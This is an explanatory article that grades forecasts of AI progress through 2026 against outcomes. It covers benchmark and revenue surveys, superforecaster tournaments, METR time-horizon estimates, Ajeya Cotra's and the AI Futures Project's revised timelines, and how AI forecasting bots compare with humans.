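| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

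SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks where scores fell short of the median forecast. *AI 2027*'s best-known miss was on the same test, so anyone who judged 2025 by it alone would have thought AI was progressing more slowly than it was. Many respondents expected scores to reach about 90%, where they thought the test would saturate. That was too optimistic for a single model, though the models Epoch AI had run had, between them, solved 87% of the problems.

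Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons to "high", which it did. Many had argued that AI was unlikely to invent truly new threats. They overlooked that AI could also reach that rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. That figure was $4.7 billion and included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion. If respondents made their forecasts by multiplying the starting figure, the outdated number explains roughly half of the error. Actual revenue grew 4.8 times, which hardly anyone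 expected.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on their 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later, so a good score for 2025 is weak evidence of who is right about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Those are strong results, but they cover only the staff who agreed to be named. The article also announced a survey for 2026, which adds a question on uplift to those on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January, and most of its questions can't be settled until the year ends.

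### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics. On AI they have done worse than specialists. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities that each group gave to what AI went on to do:

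| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts would both have scored better by answering 50% each time. Both groups expected far more progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a rule that extended the current trend.

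The institute now regularly surveys scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks rests on a handful of answers. GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, and earlier models had solved three between them.

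A survey question from spring 2026 is more informative because it used METR's time horizon. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

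The panel's medians imply a doubling time of about seven months, the rate METR first reported in 2025. Extending METR's faster trend since 2024 would have given a forecast of about 11 hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it had reached roughly 5.4 hours by November, which would mean the panel's forecast was too low and the one based on the recent trend was too high.

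The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would require the doubling time to lengthen to between two and a half and just over three years. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question and said 2028.

### Cotra's 24 hours

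Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI 2025 survey, despite predicting revenue of only $17 billion. In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for that year on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including the 24-hour median for the year-end time horizon. Cotra set that median a little above the long-run trend in case progress had recently sped up.

Then METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the January forecast was much too conservative, and guessed over 100 hours instead. One argument was that very long projects consist mostly of shorter ones. If so, AI that could do 80-hour tasks consistently might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it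 out.

The November figure from Kinniment and colleagues was 27 hours, close to the January forecast that Cotra had disowned. The March guess can be reconstructed by starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every three or four months, which gives roughly 70 to 120 hours by December. Working backwards from 27 hours at METR's 3.6-month doubling time gives only about four hours for February, so the 12-hour starting point was probably about three times too high. Some of that gap may come from the test, because METR used different tasks in November. The January forecast started from a lower figure and assumed slower growth, and those two choices seem to have offset each other.

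Cotra also listed things that AI probably would and wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. Cotra expected AI to be able to organise a child's birthday party, for example, but not a wedding for 100 guests. Many of these forecasts will have to be graded on the opinion of well-informed friends, as Cotra said at the time, but the two on mathematics are easier to grade. Cotra expected AI to be able to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and AFP reported in July that two Chinese companies' systems had perfect scores. Cotra didn't expect AI to write, from scratch, a paper worthy of a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That autumn AI found results well above that standard, regardless of who drafted the text.

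The revenue forecast may be too low again. Cotra's median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already about $67 billion in the third quarter, so the three will probably pass $110 billion if OpenAI has at least doubled its 2025 figure.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reported in January that the *AI 2027* team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the paper that many people had pushed their dates back during the past year because AI's performance was so uneven. However, METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had been twice as fast as before since the previous October.

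| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder (AC) | Lifland's median for AC | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Progress in 2025 slower than *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR, which comes after AC, likely in 2027 | The same | METR's study of Anthropic |

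The April change reflected both new measurements and a lower requirement for AC. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the 80% time horizon required for AC from three years to one. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at the new pace. So about a third of the 18-month revision came from Kokotajlo's judgment that AC was easier than he had thought, which may well be right but can't be checked against a measurement.

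The August forecast appeared wrong within three months. Even Kokotajlo's version, the boldest of the three, had given a probability of less than 4% to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study in November. Taken at face value, this is one of the worst misses in the record, and it came from forecasters usually accused of expecting too much. But the outcome is unusual because it combines a noisy measurement with an informed guess about causes.

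METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documents for Claude Opus 5.5, but that was too late to inform the August forecast.

### What company leaders said

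At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within 12. The 90% forecast therefore had a deadline of September 2025. If "the code" means all software, that forecast failed. A year later, Google DeepMind was still reporting a share of just over 75% for its own production code.

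The forecast came closer to being right inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI #149* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying around the end of 2025 that Claude had written every line of his 497 changes from the previous 30 days. Few people were more likely to reach 100% than the tool's creator, and he reported it about three months after the deadline for 90%.

Altman had written that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output. Many programmers did adopt them, and Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by February 2026. General-purpose agents attracted far fewer users, and surveys and productivity figures showed no material change in companies' output. Altman was therefore right about agents joining the workforce in one profession, but wrong about output in 2025. Because he wrote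 "may", the workforce prediction would not have been false even if no profession had adopted agents.

The forecast that 2026 would "likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights came true, and its wording now looks modest. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solved a Millennium Problem. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. A result from October is less open to this objection. Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. The algorithm refuted a hypothesis that many other results in computer science had relied on.

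### Famous predictions are a biased sample

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions. Five have been settled, and it marks only one of those as a hit. The misses include both 2025 claims by Amodei and Altman, Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists. The hit is the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had backed in a bet.

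The site's 20% success rate is a poor guide to AI forecasts in general, because the site deliberately collects the "loudest" ones, and bold predictions fail more often. Cautious predictions attract less attention but can also be wrong, as when most of the tournament's forecasters thought in 2022 that AI would probably not win a gold medal by 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches nearly the opposite verdict on company leaders. He finds that they were a little too optimistic, and that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true four months late is a miss if forecasts are scored as hits or misses, but a fairly good forecast for someone planning the next five years. Todd's rule is also useful for adjusting claims that are still open. It turns Amodei's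 January 2026 estimate of "six to 12 months" until AI does most or all of a software engineer's work into a range from July 2026 to January 2029.

Surveys are a better sample because someone fixes the questions before knowing the answers. Collections of minor predictions also help, but many are badly worded. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Peter Wildeford calls it very likely that data centres of more than one gigawatt will be fully operational before mid-2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre had 946 megawatts for its computers. The prediction narrowly missed, or possibly came true if the power for cooling counts.

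### What the errors have in common

Many of these forecasters misjudged the present as well as the future. The survey's respondents started from an old revenue figure, the LEAP panel from a time horizon that METR doubled within three weeks, and *AI 2027* from too high an estimate of uplift. Cotra's March guess probably started too high as well. Such errors are easier to fix than a wrong theory of AI progress, since a forecaster can check how old each starting figure is and ask whether a company already has something better that it hasn't released.

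The slow forecasts also tended to use the long-run trend after the pace had changed. Forecasters who knew the causes of progress could still underestimate its speed. In 2020 Cotra correctly identified growth in computing power as the main driver, but the resulting forecast centred on human-level AI in the 2050s, which is now about twenty years too late according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Todd's March 2025 article also named the right drivers, but its numbers for the end of 2026 were too low.

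An analyst at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. That supported the view that AI's test results run ahead of its usefulness. The pattern weakened in 2025, when the survey's respondents were roughly right about most benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue. Naam still finds it in OpenAI's and Google's work logs, where agents handle much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* implied. So customers have paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected, but its reliability on long office tasks has fallen short of the boldest forecasts.

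These misses are not fully independent, because most of the underestimates for 2026 stem from one change in the pace of progress in late 2025. If progress slowed next year, the same forecasters could all overestimate it.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now do some of this forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

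The comparison has weaknesses. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The entrants also see the market price on questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none clearly beat it, so copying the market would have been hard to beat.

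A live contest gives stronger evidence. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. The bot team lost by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had lost by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

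Speed is the bots' biggest advantage. Telling the Future (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, says a model can do a week's research in half an hour. That makes it practical to ask for hundreds of forecasts and update them every day.

AI progress is one of the subjects on which human and AI superforecasters are least proven. Both have underestimated it every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Their usual method is to find out how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, which works badly when the trend is changing. Telling an AI to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the AI raises every estimate without working out what fast progress would lead to. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on "if this, then what" questions about a year earlier, the AI did much worse than on ordinary questions.

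For the question about junior analysts, an AI forecaster could therefore be a good guide to whether three judges will publish their results by June 2028, since it can learn from many past committees and deadlines. Its estimate of whether a system will complete 80 of the 100 tasks is less trustworthy. Asking more bots wouldn't help much, because in the Metaculus contest teams of two to ten did about equally well and larger teams did worse.
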